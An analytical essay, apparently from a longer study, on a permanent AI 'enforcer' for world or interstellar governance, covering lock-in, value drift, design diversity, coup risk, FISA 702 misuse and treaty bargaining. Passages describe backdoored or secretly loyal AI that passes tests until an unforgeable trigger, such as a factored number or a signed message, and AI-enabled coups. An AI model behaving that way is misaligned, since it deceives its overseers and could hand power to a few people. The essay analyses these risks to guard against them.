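3. It gives important decisions to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follows the majority.
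4. When something new or very important comes up, it starts fresh copies of the original AI, gives each of them the facts in a different order, and lets them compare their conclusions.

Taking a majority vote among several systems removes most random errors. If each system independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. But if all the systems had the same flaw, they would make the same mistake, and adding more of them would not help.

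Distinguishing drift from learning is harder. If an experienced copy disagrees with a fresh one, its goals may have changed, or it may know something the fresh copy doesn't. The proposed warning signs are that the experienced copy plainly contradicts the original's stated wishes, that the original rejects its plans after hearing a fair summary of them, or that copies reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order. If the disagreement persists, the institution can choose some safe, mediocre option and keep its machines away from the argument that caused the disagreement. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or all technological and social change. Values that people or machines would abandon if they examined them closely could then last indefinitely, because the institution would prevent that examination.

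Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these checks would also block changes that come from reflection, which many people would want to keep. A fresh copy of the original AI can report that the current system has departed from what the founders wanted, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the founders were wrong.

A disloyal AI might also behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not fake. For example, it could wait for someone to show it the factors of an enormous number. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them and so could never test how it would respond. The suggested remedies are to supervise any system that receives such an input and to inspect the AI's internal workings for signs that it is waiting for one.

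The last step is to stop anyone else from overthrowing the institution. If necessary, it could assign a human-level AI to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost some $88,000, but the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. So much surveillance probably wouldn't be necessary. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from escaping to parts of space it didn't control. It would have little reason to suppress dissent, because dissenters could not win over its machines. It could even let people change its rules by voting, if the founders had set it up that way.

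The main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, since a single attack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but could not in a divided one. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about holding off challengers. They are less sure about delegation and drift, where they know of no credible objection but can't exclude every possible source of change. Lasting millions of years on Earth looks easiest, since an institution could do it by stopping all progress. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aliens aside.

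The argument makes the large assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's major powers have agreed to create and arm it. So it supports the premise that control of an enforcer could be a permanent prize, but it doesn't explain how anyone would win that control or why their rivals would allow it.

### From ten years to for ever

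MacAskill describes how a country, company or alliance that dominated the world could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then let the AGI run the country, or build every military and police machine to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the dominant power would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals.

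MacAskill compares this last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. Such a court's interpretations would be stable, but Madison owned slaves all his life, and most Americans today would not want him to have the final say. The same method could work within a single country or for a treaty between several.

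The founders don't have to solve every problem at the start. In a process MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*, the leaders of a world government secure their power for 10 years, then use those years to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. They might also lock in more over time, at first only keeping themselves in power and later making particular laws permanent. In an emergency this could look reasonable, since surveillance that catches people making biological weapons also helps whoever is in charge stay in power.

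If the first period lasts 10 years and each one after it lasts twice as long as the last, 17 periods add up to more than a million years. Leaders with a 5% chance of losing power in each period would have about a 42% chance of lasting through all 17. That is very stable for a government, but it isn't permanent, because they would almost certainly lose power eventually if the risk stayed at 5%. Permanence requires the risk to shrink from one period to the next. If it started at 5% and halved each time, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. So a regime reaches escape velocity when its risk of losing power falls fast enough, which may happen long before it looks unshakeable.

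### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought calls its space enforcer a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that does little more than keep the peace and protect property. The proposal leaves many questions of government open, but the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. Before any probe leaves, people settle the enforcer's design and code. This might mean delaying departures, perhaps until technology has nearly stopped advancing, so that the designers know what to guard against.
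2. Every probe carries a copy. A very slow probe, or one without machinery that can copy itself, would pose no threat and could in principle go without, but nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Sending enforcers later would be reckless, because a colony might outrun or overpower a late arrival.
3. In the new star system, the enforcer keeps its decisive strategic advantage, partly by checking that each new superintelligence either shares its goals or can't interfere with it.
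4. It watches for attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable its own monitoring, possibly by observing every large industrial facility. It may also audit what computers are running.
5. It blocks probes that lack a copy of the enforcer or that break rules against wasteful races for territory. Inside the system, it blocks whatever the code forbids, such as creating suffering on an astronomical scale.
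6. It accepts updates from "legitimate authorities". If everyone votes for a new prohibition, all the enforcers add it to their codes. If somebody discovers a new way of destroying the universe, all of them get a warning to look out for it.

Besides collecting taxes for public goods, the enforcer might uphold contracts between people in different galaxies, who would otherwise wait millions of years to learn they had been cheated.

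The update procedure works poorly over long distances. A message to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years, and because the universe is expanding, colonies that are far enough away will eventually stop receiving messages. Their code then becomes final, even if nobody thinks it is finished. Forethought doesn't expect to need warnings about new dangers, because people will probably know which disasters are physically possible before they leave the solar system. That seems plausible for physics but less so for suffering, since people may still be changing their minds about which beings can suffer long after the probes have gone.

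In a footnote, Forethought relaxes its demand for complete reliability to an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future. Based on its figures of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, there might be 10<sup>15</sup> enforcers, and each would need a lifetime failure rate well below one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The expected number of failures is also an awkward target if all the enforcers share a design. A 1% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail would give an expected 10<sup>13</sup> failures, even with a 99% chance of no failures at all.

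### How a mistake would last

A code can forbid too much. Forethought is glad that no past government could lock in its laws indefinitely, and warns that an expansive code which people couldn't easily change might close off moral and social progress. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had given other powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. Neyman uses this example to argue that an enforcer should block early claims to space, but the same two objections would apply to the enforcer's own code if its writers knew as little about the future.

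A negotiated code may also contain clauses that nobody would defend on principle. Neyman suggests that China might join only if the code made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, and finds encouragement in the US Constitution, whose framers managed to compromise over the slave trade. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves only until 1808, and Congress banned it as soon as it could. But the Constitution set no end date for slavery itself, and ending it took a civil war. An enforcer built to prevent wars might have stopped that one and so preserved slavery.

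A code can also forbid too little. Suppose it bans the gigantic particle accelerators that somebody might use to trigger vacuum decay, and a colonist then finds a way to trigger it in a laboratory. The enforcer might do nothing, because the colonist had broken no rule. An enforcer that followed the code's purpose as well as its wording would handle this better, but it would also have far more room to treat harmless activities as forbidden.

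If the code may be wrong, people need a way to change it, and the hard part is then choosing the rule for approving changes. Suppose five powers vote on each change, and they decide independently. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a good change and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one.

| Rule | A good change passes | A bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

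If somebody proposes a bad change every decade, a simple majority will almost certainly pass at least one within a thousand years, even if majority rule looks attractive for a single vote. One bad change could make the mistake permanent by abolishing the procedure for making further changes. Requiring unanimity cuts the thousand-year risk to about 3%, and good changes would still pass after about three attempts on average. Over a million years, though, even unanimity would let a bad change through. These estimates also assume that votes are independent, which makes unanimity look better than it is, because a power that benefits from a mistake will veto the correction every time.

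The machines could also be flawed. Every enforcer is stronger than the colony it guards, so if they all shared one design, a bug in it could ruin every colony at once. Forethought suggests using several designs to enforce the same code, but points out that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies, and each design independently has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw.

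| Number of designs | At least one is flawed | All are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | practically nil |
| 100 | 63% | practically nil |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | practically nil |

In every row, ten colonies on average end up with a flawed enforcer. The rows differ in whether the failures happen together. If a flawed enforcer harms only its own colony, 1,000 designs are better, because about 990 colonies survive and there is practically no chance of losing them all. If one failure is enough to destroy everyone, a single design is much better, with a 1% chance of disaster instead of near certainty. To lower the risk from 1,000 designs to 1%, each design would have to be about a thousand times less likely to fail.

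An intermediate kind of flaw leaves a colony unguarded, so that disaster happens only if somebody there causes it. With diverse designs, about ten of the 1,000 colonies would be unguarded. On Ord's illustrative figure of one in a million per unguarded colony per century, their combined risk would be one in 100,000 per century. A single design starts out with the same average risk, because there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 colonies are unguarded. The choice hardly matters over a few centuries, but over millions of years some unguarded colony would eventually destroy everyone under the diverse approach, whereas the single design would still have a 99% chance of having no flaw. If an enforcer's failures can spread, the case for a single design gets stronger the longer the enforcer has to last.

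### Keeping mistakes small or temporary

The simplest way to limit mistakes is to give the enforcer less to do. Neyman wants to leave ordinary murders to national police, and to let people settle the larger questions later, when they are safer and have better advice. His enforcer would still prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, as well as early claims to space, AI-enforced authoritarianism and underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion. Someone would have to define each of the last three. Underhanded tactics are harder to define than invasion, and a ban on them could cover much of ordinary diplomacy.

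*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that writers who worry about lock-in underestimate how well markets and democracies correct mistakes. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society but wrongly concluded that they would end in crisis, because he couldn't foresee how institutions would respond. Trade and the invention of substitutes can shift wealth elsewhere even if a few people grab most of the resources in space. Governments can also break up companies that get too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

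This is a good reason not to assume that every early mistake lasts, but it is less reassuring for an enforcer's builders. An enforcer that protects property would allow trade, but a strict code might treat breaking up an interstellar monopoly as theft. And if liberal societies succeed by finding solutions nobody could have predicted, a code that has to be right in advance is likely to fail. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine large regions of space agreeing on basic constitutional ground rules. A short code for an enforcer could closely resemble those rules, as long as people could still revise it.

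More time to think would help with whatever the code does contain. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes gaining that time in short steps. ("Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on track to reach a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be.) The leading country might pause AI development for a month, then extend the pause if it needed longer. A world convention might write a constitution that lasted only a year, then renegotiate it. Each step would be a much smaller commitment than a pause of several decades, and the people deciding whether to continue would know more than anyone does now.

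Jacob Watts replied that a series of longer and longer constitutions could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year, which is how lock-in escape velocity works. Much depends on what happens if the parties can't agree. They have to keep choosing a temporary constitution that lapses by default, but if it continues by default, anyone who likes it can keep it in place by stalling. Goldstein and Salib have a related worry about the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. They think it sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

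An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, even if nobody recognises it. Forethought suggests that enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies can no longer affect each other. On some cosmological theories, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of people might ever live under surveillance. But a cruel civilisation could torture its inhabitants as soon as its enforcer shut down. The shutdown would also come much too late to protect people from mistakes during the first billion years.

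On Earth an enforcer could stop much sooner, but rivals would know the date and could spend the years before it preparing. Countries could instead negotiate when to end it. A commenter on Neyman's proposal observed, though, that countries bargain today knowing that war is the last resort, so if an enforcer bans war, the outcome depends on what happens when talks fail. If the enforcer keeps running by default, the country it suits best has no reason to agree to shutting it down.

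People could also test an enforcer inside the solar system before sending copies elsewhere. They might expand the resources under its protection tenfold, see what went wrong, fix it and expand again. This would probably catch the common failures while they were still easy to correct, but it couldn't show that the enforcer was nearly as reliable as Forethought wants. If 1,000 settlements ran for a century without a single failure, and failures were independent, people could be about 95% confident that the risk was below 0.3% per settlement per century. The tests would almost certainly miss a flaw that appeared once in a million centuries, or one that every copy shared but that appeared only in the conditions of another star system.

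## Misuse by those who build or run it

Even an enforcer with no flaws would be a disaster if it obeyed the wrong people. The case against building one assumes that whoever controls an unbeatable enforcer controls everyone. Governments have long faced a smaller version of this problem with their own armies.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army strong enough to beat the state's enemies, but an army that strong can usually overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

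A general who overthrows the government inherits its enemies. When Mali's army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, the country still had a Tuareg rebellion to deal with. McMahon and Slantchev think the usual view overlooks this when it holds that dangerous enemies make coups more likely because the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet them.

In their model, a ruler picks a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then whoever is in charge has to face an outside enemy. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Let the ruler's own guards have strength 1, the army strength *x* (its resources multiplied by the general's competence) and the enemy strength *T*. The general gets 1 if he ends up ruling, *b* if he keeps his present position and 0 if he loses to anybody,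 and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

*b* × *x*/(*x* + *T*) ≥ *x*/(*x* + 1) × *x*/(*x* + *T*) − *c*

The left side is the value of his present position multiplied by the chance of surviving the enemy. The right side is the chance of winning both the coup and the war after it, minus the cost of the coup. McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. At those values, if the army is four times as strong as the guards, the general's choice depends on the enemy.

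| Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Coup |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

A strong enemy keeps the general loyal because he might well lose everything soon after taking power. So a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup by keeping the army small enough. The largest safe army is about 2.2 against an enemy of strength 1 and about 4.5 against an enemy of strength 4. Giving a good general fewer resources works better for the ruler than appointing an incompetent one, which some scholars have suggested rulers need to do.

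Coups happen in this model only if the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who is almost sure that the enemy has strength 4 will provide an army of about that strength. If the general then learns that the enemy's strength is only 1, he will attempt a coup. Other researchers have found that coups are rarer during wars and crises, when the threat is obvious to everyone. This finding supports the model only weakly, because other explanations also fit and it is hard to measure how much rulers and generals disagree.

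This is fairly reassuring about ordinary armies but not about an enforcer, where the "general" is anyone who can give it orders or change its goals. The ruler in the model relies on an enemy that frightens the general and on an army small enough for the guards to have a chance against it. An enforcer is supposed to have no rivals and to be unbeatable. If *T* is zero and *x* is enormous, the condition for loyalty becomes *b* + *c* ≥ 1. The people at the controls must already be nearly as well off as they would be ruling the world, or they must stand to lose a great deal by taking over. McMahon and Slantchev assume that this is not true of any general.

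The information problem would probably be worse too. An enforcer's operators would know much more than anyone else about which technologies were dangerous. They couldn't always share what they knew, because explaining how to destroy a city might teach somebody to do it. If they asked for wider powers to deal with a danger, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was real.

### Pushing asteroids the wrong way

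The closest technical parallel is asteroid defence. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, pointed out that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect a harmless one towards it. Deflecting one towards Earth would be harder, but not many times harder.

They put the odds of finding an asteroid on course to wreck civilisation in the 21st century at about one in 5,000. They didn't know the odds of misuse but thought they were probably much higher. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre across that crossed Earth's orbit, and perhaps one a century would pass close enough for somebody to steer it into Earth. One candidate, 1991 OA, would come within reach in 2070, and nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect it. But there were probably about 2,000 such asteroids in all. Cataloguing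 them all is the obvious first step in defending Earth, but it would also give an attacker a suitable one every few years.

A defence that removed the whole natural risk would make Earth safer only if the chance of misuse stayed below about one in 500,000 per year. It is hard to think of any weapon people could trust that much. Sagan and Ostro dismissed sharing the technology among many nations, or giving it only to the United Nations, as "wildly unrealistic at present".

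Sagan and Ostro recommended cataloguing the asteroids but not developing ways to move them until somebody found one on a collision course, since there would probably be decades of warning. This advice doesn't carry over well to an enforcer. Bostrom worried that a dangerous invention might arrive with days or hours of warning, and it would be too late to put an enforcer on a probe that had already left. Sagan and Ostro had the same difficulty with long-period comets, which might arrive with only a few months' notice. They thought a defence against those was probably unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

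A later reply, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (an SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid), gives several reasons to think the threat is smaller than Sagan implied, though they may weaken over long periods. Sagan and Ostro had also mentioned some mitigating factors. Many countries would probably be watching any large asteroid that came near Earth, and steering it would take several nuclear explosions, which somebody might detect. But these safeguards work only if other countries can respond. Another country might have time to deflect an asteroid that had been steered towards Earth, but nobody could resist an enforcer.

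Sagan illustrated the danger with the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. According to Skeptic, the inhabitants drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had been protecting the city, and their enemies then wiped them out.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Rulers' dependence on other people may offer similar protection. Rulers need soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and clerks to compile lists, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

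Coup plotters have to prepare in secret, trust one another not to back out, and win over or neutralise the units that aren't in on the plot. If a coup needs 20 officers and each has an independent 80% chance of going along, all 20 will do so only about 1% of the time. Real officers' choices are not independent, since many will join whichever side seems to be winning, but the plotters still can't be sure of them in advance. McMahon and Slantchev speculate that very large and complicated armies may be harder to use for a coup, which might help explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies stayed out of politics. They expect few countries to have armies large enough for this to matter.

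If one machine in an army of identical copies would obey a criminal order, they all would, so the army's size would offer no protection. But human refusal was never reliable, and ordinary soldiers and officials carried out the worst crimes of the 20th century. Designers could in principle build machines that refused more dependably than people do, but someone has to decide to do that, and the people with the most influence over the design may have the most to gain from obedient machines.

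*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. All three would be available to people building or running an enforcer.

In the simplest form of misuse, the leaders of an institution replace its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. An enforcer would pose this danger if it answered to an officeholder, such as a president or the chair of a council, and would carry out orders that went beyond its code. That person could tell the enforcer to treat a protest movement as preparation for a forbidden attack, without having to break into the system or get any officer or judge to agree.

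An AI can also be secretly loyal to one person. It might appear to serve the public and pass every test, yet be ready to help that person take power when an opportunity arose. A company executive or a foreign intelligence service could arrange this during training, and if the AI later helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. In an enforcer, the loyalty could stay hidden until the machines were armed and everyone else had disarmed. The instruction to act might be a message with the culprit's digital signature, which testers could not feasibly forge to expose the loyalty.

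The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The people building an enforcer would almost certainly have such access, because an enforcer has to be stronger than anything that could challenge it. They could use the other systems in their laboratory to take over before the enforcer was finished. If they took over after it was finished, the code would help them stay in power, because it forbids anyone from building an AI strong enough to overpower the enforcer.

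### A government with no neighbours

People can sometimes leave a country with a bad government. The Cato Institute, arguing against world government, says people harmed by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Caplan's argument about succession supports the same conclusion, since a world government would have no foreign rivals.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a book chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. For comparison, Sagan and Ostro's odds imply about a 0.2% chance of a natural asteroid catastrophe over a thousand years. Caplan called his number guesswork. It also covers every way such a government might arise, so it doesn't isolate how much an enforcer would add to the risk. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a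 legal blog, thought that a world government, if one existed, would have a far lower than 50% chance of turning totalitarian within a century or two, but that the risk was still high enough to worry about.

Caplan also described a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doom lead people to accept a world government that then turns totalitarian, though he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He argued that few problems of the 20th century were as intolerable as they seemed, and that doing nothing was often better than the cure. Countries that left poverty alone often grew rich gradually, while some that waged total war on poverty starved. This is a useful warning against panic, but his examples are all problems that a country can survive while it waits, and patience would work less well if somebody really could destroy a civilisation from a laboratory.

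A narrow enforcer would also differ from the governments Caplan had in mind, because it would leave separate countries in place. Someone mistreated in one country could move to another, and the code might protect their right to do so. Moving would not help if the enforcer itself became the oppressor. In Forethought's version, colonists could leave a star system only on a probe carrying its own copy of the enforcer, so they could not escape it by leaving.

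### A search tool with too many uses

Most misuse would probably be less dramatic than a coup. A well-documented example involves Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies demand that American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The resulting database also includes messages from Americans who correspond with those foreigners. To search it, investigators at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) need a factual reason to expect foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

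In May 2023 the court that oversees the programme unsealed an April 2022 opinion, which revealed that the FBI had improperly used the database 278,000 times, McBrien (2023) reported for Lawfare. The improper searches covered crime victims, people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the identifiers in that search met the legal standard, according to the Cato Institute. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, lists members of Congress, officials and journalists among the targets of other baseless searches.

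The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many searches were proper, and news reports disagree about the period it covers. Some of the searches did little direct harm. In one set, the court found that "no raw Section 702 information was accessed", according to Anchorage Daily News (2023). Common Dreams reported that a senior FBI official said analysts had misunderstood the standard and had to take more training. The FBI says it has since made significant changes. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) reports that the court complained of a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries" but still approved the FBI's revised procedures.

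This could happen without a plot because the analysts had a database that was meant for one purpose but worked just as well for others. An enforcer's sensors would probably tempt its operators in the same way, and they could follow an improper search with force. Oversight partly worked in this case, but it depended on institutions that the FBI could not overpower. The public knows about these searches because Justice Department officials could review them, a court could criticise them in writing, and the opinion eventually came out.

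Events since then show the risk of relying on expiry dates. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not acted, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection continue until that certification expires. In November the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Critics want investigators to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, one critic, Laperruque (2026), accuses the Trump administration of misusing the programme again and illegally withholding a newer court rebuke. If that is right, even the part of the oversight that worked in 2023 depends on the government's willingness to publish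 such rebukes.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A supplier's refusal can slow a government down, but other companies may be willing to sell. Limiting use to lawful purposes protects people only as far as the law does, and a government may be able to change the law.

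### Machines that refuse

An AI trained to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, would be the most direct replacement for a soldier's conscience. Such a system, sometimes called *law-following AI*, would check each instruction against the law. If the training worked, every copy would refuse such orders, without needing a soldier's courage or worrying about a pension or family.

Refusing illegal orders is simpler for an enforcer than for a general-purpose army. An army needs orders all the time, and the legality of many of them is unclear. An enforcer with a short code should need very few, and it could refuse everything outside the code without having to interpret a whole country's laws. It would be safer for the enforcer to decline an order than to arrest the person who gave it, because an unbeatable machine that punished people for orders it judged illegal would have the final say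 on the law, with no way to appeal.

The system is most vulnerable to whoever can retrain it. A dictator can't overnight replace every officer who might refuse an order, but somebody with access to an AI's weights could remove its refusals and copy the new version everywhere. Builders could prevent this by making the enforcer impossible to change, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. If they allow changes, they have to decide who may approve them, and the enforcer will follow the law only as reliably as that procedure is protected. A group that captured the legislature could also make its orders legal before giving them, unless the code forbade some actions even when ordinary law allowed them.

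### Watching the builders

Hidden loyalties usually get into the enforcer during training, so outsiders most need to be watching then. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out internal checks for a possible project in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project from training new models or giving existing ones wider permissions. Auditors inside the project would examine how it managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, in a process that had to resolve the dispute. Another division would plan for emergencies, including an attempted power grab from within.

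Such a project would also need a fast way to raise the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American agencies set up in 1959 to report urgent intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

These measures would make a secret takeover harder, because the plotters would have to deceive or recruit more people. Most of them also bring people back into the process while they can still stop it. But the checks belong to one government, so they would do little to reassure people in other countries if that whole government were behind the plan. Outside auditors would need to see the training data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model, and to confirm that the version they examined was the one put into service. Even then they might miss a hidden goal. Researchers can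 sometimes find one that colleagues have deliberately put in a model, but nobody can certify that a model has none.

### Limiting what the operators can see and do

Forethought proposes to address the surveillance problem with *structured transparency*, which means designing a system so that people can learn one particular fact without learning everything else. For example, some airport scanners mark a suspicious spot on a generic outline of a body, so the guard never sees the passenger undressed. A monitor could examine a factory's records inside a sealed computer and report only whether the factory was building a forbidden weapon.

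The search on the 19,000 donors shows what this might achieve. If the database had required evidence of foreign ties for each name, the analyst would have got results for only eight identifiers. The same approach could work on a much larger scale. Suppose a monitor watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each year. Human reviewers would look into about 8,000 innocent people annually, which is bad for those people but far less intrusive than officials browsing through everyone's lives.

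Forethought would also vary the amount of monitoring with the danger. A few people evading galactic taxes would do little harm, but monitoring for attempts to trigger vacuum decay would have to be extremely reliable. This makes sense as long as the most dangerous activities don't look like ordinary laboratory work.

Structured transparency restricts what the operators find out but not what they can do with the weapons, so an enforcer would also need a provable limit on its powers. Engineers can already prove that a program matches a mathematical description of what it should do, and have done so for small operating-system kernels, the core software that controls a computer's other programs. A similar proof might show that an enforcer's weapons could never fire without approval from a separate system that checked each use against the code.

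A proof covers only what the description covers, though. It is fairly easy to define a spacecraft moving at close to the speed of light, or a particle accelerator above a certain length. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a war of conquest or of astronomical suffering, let alone a proof that a neural network would recognise every case and nothing else. So these guarantees look more achievable for an enforcer that bans a few kinds of machine than for one that has to judge whether a border clash is an invasion. Forethought's code falls in between, since it forbids both destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering.

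Researchers at Forethought say that without strong guarantees that an enforcer would uphold only its narrow code, they "would probably oppose it". They think such guarantees will probably be possible eventually, but for now they would not trust any government with this power, because technology for finding terrorists can also find political dissidents. Some of the pieces exist in 2026, including verified software on a small scale and ways of answering narrow questions about private data, but there is still no proof about how a superintelligence would behave, which is the most important piece.

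Inspectors from outside the project would have to confirm that the machines ran the program described in the proof and that the hardware contained no back door. They would have to do this before the enforcer got its weapons, because builders whose machines were already unbeatable could refuse the inspection.

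## Why rivals would struggle to agree on one

The surest way for outsiders to inspect an enforcer before it gets its weapons is to help build it. If the United States and China built one together, neither could write the code alone or train the machines in secret. But they would have to agree on the terms, be convinced that nobody had tampered with the machines, and then give up so much military power that neither could back out. The project could fail at any of these steps, even if both governments preferred a shared enforcer to an arms race.

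### Holding out for better terms

In the 1980s many political scientists treated cooperation between states mainly as a problem of cheating. Two states both gain from keeping a deal, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other complied. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation can deter both from cheating, so a longer relationship should make cooperation easier. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to agree on a deal before they can keep it. Expecting a longer relationship makes agreement harder, because each side has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

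Suppose two powers are choosing between two codes. Both would rather have either code than none, but each values its favourite at 0.1 more per year than the other code. The total value of that difference depends on how long the code lasts and how much the power cares about the future. A discount factor of 0.99 means that a benefit next year counts for 99% as much as the same benefit this year.

| How long the code lasts | Discount factor 0.8 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
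|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 years | 0.50 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| For ever | 0.50 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a government values each year's benefits at 0.99 times those of the year before, and would gain 0.6 a year from the code it prefers and 0.5 from the one it likes less. Getting the better code is then worth about 1 more in total if the code lasts ten years, and 10 more if it is permanent. While the government holds out, it gets neither. If the benefits of a deal are available only for the next ten years, holding out is worthwhile only if the rival gives in within a year. If they last for ever, it is worthwhile to wait up to 18 years.

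The column for 0.8 is a reason not to overstate this. A government that cares mostly about the next few years would bargain over a permanent code much as it would over a ten-year one. Many governments are like that, though one that seriously considers a permanent enforcer probably cares more than most about the long run.

Fearon's model has two states that each hold out for their preferred deal until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the temptation to cheat, in which they keep or break the deal they chose. Let *x* and *y* be the yearly values to one state of its better and worse deals (the other state gets 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*), *r* the yearly discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ what each state loses per year while there is no deal. The prize for holding out is (*x* − *y*)/*r*. Whenever the states don't settle at once, the average wait is

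(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%, so the average wait is one year. With a discount rate of 1%, it would be ten years.

States rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they expect the other side to break, so an enforcer that could guarantee compliance would give them a reason to start. But it would also raise the stakes. Without an enforcer, a lopsided treaty between equals is hard to sustain because the loser is tempted to walk out. An enforcer would uphold a lopsided code as firmly as a fair one, so each side would have more to gain and more to lose in the negotiations.

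Fear of disaster might speed up agreement. If both governments thought that carrying on without a deal might kill everyone, each would expect to lose much more by waiting. With losses ten times as high, the average wait in Fearon's example falls from a year to about five weeks. But fear also weakens a government's bargaining position. In a version of the model where neither state knows how much the other is losing, the one that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and gets its way. So a government that was terrified of uncontrolled AI would have a reason to seem relaxed about it.

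Fearon says the most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can compromise or compensate each other, and when both sides know what the other would accept, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Long standoffs can still happen when they don't know, because holding out is one way for a side to show that it can tolerate delay. Some terms would also be hard to compromise on. An enforcer would either stop an invasion of Taiwan or not. Diplomats can write an ambiguous sentence about that, but the machine would eventually have to interpret it.

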